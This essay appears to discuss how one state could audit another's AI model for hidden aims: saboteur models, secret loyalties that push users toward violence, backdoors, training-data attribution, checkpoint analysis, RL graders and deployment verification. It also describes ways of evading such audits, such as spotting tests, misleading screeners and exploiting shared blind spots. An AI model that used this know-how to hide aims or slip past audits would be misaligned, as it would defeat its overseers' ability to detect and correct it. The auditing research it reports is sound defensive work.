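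Conversation can be enough if the model isn't hiding anything. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A researcher reviewed the most suspicious ones and correctly sorted all five models within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was hard to find among thousands of conversations. B would face the same problem with A's far larger record.

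Most of these auditors were 2025 models, so newer ones would probably do better. But A's newest models might also be better at hiding.

### Searching for a secret loyalty

B might especially fear that A's model has a secret loyalty, meaning it covertly serves a particular person or state but otherwise behaves normally. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small models of this kind. When a user held extreme views that could benefit one particular politician, the models encouraged the user to act on those views, for example through violence or sabotage. They did this in about 70 per cent of such conversations, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

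Five standard questioning techniques detected nothing until the auditors knew the politician's name. Even then, the best result was 17 per cent. Screening the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations into ordinary ones, took 100 at random and had an AI model rate how worrying each was. When 12.5 per cent of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were harmful. When 3.125 per cent was harmful, one of the three with the top rating was.

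One real find is enough to start an investigation, but B would also have to deal with false alarms. In the 3.125 per cent sample, the screener gave its top rating to two of the roughly 97 harmless conversations. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. A could also fill its data with text meant to mislead an AI screener. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor this way and failed, but they think a more skilled attacker might succeed.

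A complicated aim may leave more evidence than a simple one. An ordinary backdoor, with one fixed trigger sentence and one fixed response, took fewer than 900 training examples to become completely reliable. The loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, though A might need fewer with better data.

Searches can also turn up habits nobody was looking for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined the fine-tuning data of the open model Tulu 3 and found that maths questions in a special format led the model to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers. This habit is harmless, but like a backdoor, it has a trigger and a response.

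### Tracing a behaviour to the examples behind it

If B's tests turn up something strange, B will want to know which training examples caused it. A simple method called TracIn, which *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes in a study of reinforcement learning, estimates this from saved checkpoints:

influence of example z ≈ Σ η × (∇L(z) · ∇L(v))

Here v is a sample of the behaviour, L is the model's error, η is the step size, and Σ adds up the results over the checkpoints. Suppose that at one checkpoint of a two-weight model the slopes of the error are (2, 1) for the example and (3, −1) for the behaviour. Multiplying them item by item and adding gives 6 − 1 = 5. With a step size of 0.1, training on the example lowered the error on the behaviour by about 0.5, so the example helped teach the behaviour. A negative result would mean that training on the example raised that error.

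Older methods of estimating a training example's influence ignore how an early example changes the effect of all the later ones. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) accounts for this by calculating through the entire training run how the final result would change if each example counted slightly less. Adding up these effects gives a prediction of what would happen if a group of examples were missing. Ilyas and Engstrom tested such predictions on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, by removing random groups of 1 per cent from its fine-tuning data and retraining. The correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing.

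A verified record is most useful for tracing here because it gives B the starting weights and data order. B can then examine what an example did to A's particular model, instead of only estimating what the data does on average. The method requires training in which small changes to the data have small effects. Many standard training routines don't meet this condition, but developers can often adjust them to meet it.

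With exact tracing, answering each question about the model's behaviour takes about as much computation as the training run itself (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026). For Llama 3.1, each question would take 16,384 chips roughly two months. For the fine-tuning on attack code in the earlier example, it would take one chip about a week. Exact tracing would therefore be practical for B on short fine-tuning stages but not on pre-training. Storage is a smaller problem, because the calculation can work from a few checkpoints (*GUILD*, 2026). Chen's team also found a way to answer many questions approximately from a smaller number of passes through the run, but the largest language model they tried it on had only 92 million weights.

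The methods that need less computation improved in October 2026. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tracing methods could find the documents from which a model with 4 billion weights had learned invented facts. TRAK, a widely used method, found about 90 per cent of the documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10 per cent when there were 50. The evidence was in a few words of each document, and averaging over the whole text obscured it.

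Yu and colleagues gave more weight to words that the model already predicted confidently, and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. This raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The main comparison took about 2,400 chip-hours, which a state could easily supply. But the answers in these tests were single words, and an ordinary keyword search also did well. B would have no keyword to search for when tracing a tendency to deceive, so it should expect worse results.

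### Removing data and comparing checkpoints

A tracing score only suggests a cause. To test it, B can resume training from the last checkpoint before the suspect data, leave that data out and see whether the behaviour still appears. B should keep everything else the same, including the order of the remaining data, or it won't know what caused any difference.

Yu and colleagues used such a test on a separate collection of facts. After they removed the documents that the best older method ranked highest, the retrained model's accuracy on those facts fell by 30 per cent. With their improvements, it fell by 46 per cent. Even the best method left much of the knowledge in place, probably because other documents contained the same facts. An aim that A had spread over thousands of documents might also survive. The test also takes a lot of computation if the suspect data came early in pre-training,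 because B then has to repeat nearly the whole run.

Checkpoints can reveal behaviour that is hard to find in the finished model. While Lamerton and Roger's ordinary backdoor was forming, the model gave the secret response to 21 per cent of prompts without the trigger after about 1,000 training examples, but to only 1 per cent after 16,000. An inspector who tried 20 such prompts would have had a 99 per cent chance of seeing the response at the earlier point, compared with 18 per cent at the later one. If A's checkpoints were too far apart, B could re-run the segment between two of them and save more.

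B can also use checkpoints to find when a behaviour began. If the behaviour persists once it appears, B can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the run that can't contain the start, and repeat. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten tests. B then needs to read closely only the data used between the last checkpoint without the behaviour and the first one with it, although earlier data may have contributed.

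### Text written by other models

Much of A's fine-tuning data may come from other AI models. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that such data can be opaque even in a fully published model, because readers have to place some trust in the developers of the model that wrote it. Reading the text isn't enough, because the experiments on subliminal learning showed that harmless-looking text can pass on hidden traits. In Egler and colleagues' tests, the auditor detected this attack less often than any other. When it did detect the attack, this was often because it had mistaken the instruction to reply only with numbers for an attempt to switch off the model's safeguards.

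B would need to know how A produced the text. The team at Anthropic created its sabotaging models by telling a model to sabotage the company's work and recording what it did. They then deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning, and trained on the rest. A record that began with the finished training text would leave out the clearest evidence of what the data was for. A's commitment should therefore cover the instructions and the fingerprint of the model that wrote the text. If the software gave exactly repeatable results, B could then have that model regenerate a sample of the text and check that it matched.

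This would prove which model wrote the text, but the chain of training records that B needs might soon end at another company's model, or at an old one whose training nobody logged. B could then only test that model, screen its output and treat the result as less certain. A could make verification easier by using models with complete training records to write the text for the fine-tuning stages that shape behaviour most.

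### The grader in reinforcement learning

Tracing is less reliable in reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small language model to answer one nonsense word with another. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, a hidden rule gave a large bonus to some of the attempts that contained the second word. Tracing methods seemed to find these attempts four to five times as often as chance. But ranking the steps by how much they changed the model worked about as well, so the methods had mostly found the steps where the model learned anything at all. Results for single attempts changed from one run to the next.

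In a closely related set of three runs, retraining without the rewarded attempts did reduce how often the model gave the secret word, by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other attempts made no difference. In one run the model still gave the word 65 per cent of the time because a short fine-tuning stage had already taught it the association, so B would have to check every stage.

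Here the grader is more informative than the attempts. Anyone who read Nautiyal's scoring code would have seen the bonus for the secret word without tracing anything. So B should ask for the tasks, the attempts, the scores and every version of the code or model that assigned the scores. B can then rerun the grader on logged attempts to check their scores.

If the grader is a language model, B can't find a bias towards A by reading its code. B could instead give it pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, such as which country a policy would benefit, and check whether it consistently gives the answer favouring A a higher score. B would also need the grader's training record, for the same reasons as with a model that writes training text. Even a fair grader can reward unwanted behaviour that it fails to detect, so B should also check the high-scoring attempts for shortcuts.

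### How much a clean audit should reassure B

If B's inspectors do all this and find nothing, how far B's suspicion should fall depends on how often such an audit would catch a hidden aim. In an invented example, B thinks before the audit that there is a 20 per cent chance that A's model has a hidden aim, and the audit wrongly fails 5 per cent of harmless models. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have a hidden aim and 800 would not.

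| | Audit catches 75% of hidden aims | Audit catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a hidden aim that pass | 50 | 160 |
| Harmless models that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Chance of a hidden aim after a pass | 50 / 810 = 6% | 160 / 920 = 17% |
| Chance of a hidden aim after a fail | 150 / 190 = 79% | 40 / 80 = 50% |

The better audit cuts B's suspicion by more than two thirds, while the weaker one hardly changes it. Five weak audits would lower B's suspicion to about 10 per cent if each had an independent chance of success. If they all have the same blind spot and A knows about it, the later audits give B almost no further reassurance.

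B can't determine from the published experiments which column applies. Three of the four teams in the Marks game succeeded, which is 75 per cent, but with so few teams a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 19 to 99 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is close to the average success rate for the hardest models in AuditBench, whose auditors had no access to training data. In both cases the researchers chose the secret. A state could test its secrets against every published method and use whatever the methods failed to detect, so B would be wise to assume a lower rate than the experiments suggest.

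### Is the deployed system the verified one?

Everything B learns applies only to the system it inspected. Zingg and colleagues note that people using a closed model over the internet have to trust that the company is running the model it advertises and trust that later updates won't change its behaviour. Users can compare the answers with the advertised model's usual style, but this is unlikely to reveal a small change.

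B can do better by using network taps to record the deployed system's answers, then using exact replay to check that the verified weights reproduce them. This would work at a data centre that serves customers. A is much less likely to allow taps on a military system, and copies on separate machines may never send anything through a monitored cable.

The same weights can behave differently under different instructions, so an inspector needs to check more than whether the weights match. In AuditBench, the researchers told each model that it was "PRISM-4", an invented assistant, without mentioning the hidden behaviour. Some models had learned about their behaviour from documents about PRISM-4, so an auditor who left out the name might have missed the behaviour. A's commitment should therefore cover the standing instructions, the tools the system can use, any stored memory and any small sets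 of added weights.

Using the real instructions and tools also makes the tests more realistic, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an AI auditor the instructions, tools and code from real deployments. Their measure of how well the test conversations passed for real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, so many were still recognisable as tests.

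B needs to check the model again after each update. If A changes only the instructions, B can repeat the tests that depend on them. If A fine-tunes the model, B needs the record of the added training and should repeat the behavioural tests, because even a short run can change behaviour broadly. Developers update their models often, so the two states would have to agree on which changes can wait for a routine inspection and which need approval first.

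### What disclosure could cost A

The files that help an inspector understand a model can also help an attacker. Zingg and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Someone with the weights can calculate inputs that get past the model's safeguards, or remove the safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning. The training data shows which languages the model has seen little of, and harmful requests in those languages are more likely to succeed. Anyone who knows how A filters its data can write poisoned documents that pass the filter. Some attacks developed on one model also work on others, so disclosing A's model might put other models at risk too.

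A can't easily repair such weaknesses afterwards. Software developers can usually fix a fault by changing a few lines of code, but light retraining often fails to remove a weakness from a language model and sometimes only hides it better. Removing it reliably may require training the model again from scratch. If B's inspectors learned of a weakness, B could exploit it for as long as A used the model.

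B might even find a backdoor that a third country had planted without A's knowledge. B would then have a reason to keep quiet and use it. The agreement could require inspectors to report any backdoor to A immediately, but A couldn't be sure that they had reported everything they found.

Zingg and colleagues study models whose developers publish everything. A would lose much less by opening its files only in a sealed room than by publishing them, and it could use confidential proofs to settle some narrow questions without opening the files at all. But a good audit is open-ended, so inspectors follow clues, write new tests and look at whatever seems odd, and each extra freedom gives them another chance to learn something useful for an attack. A would also have to let them report a serious finding in enough detail for B to act on it.
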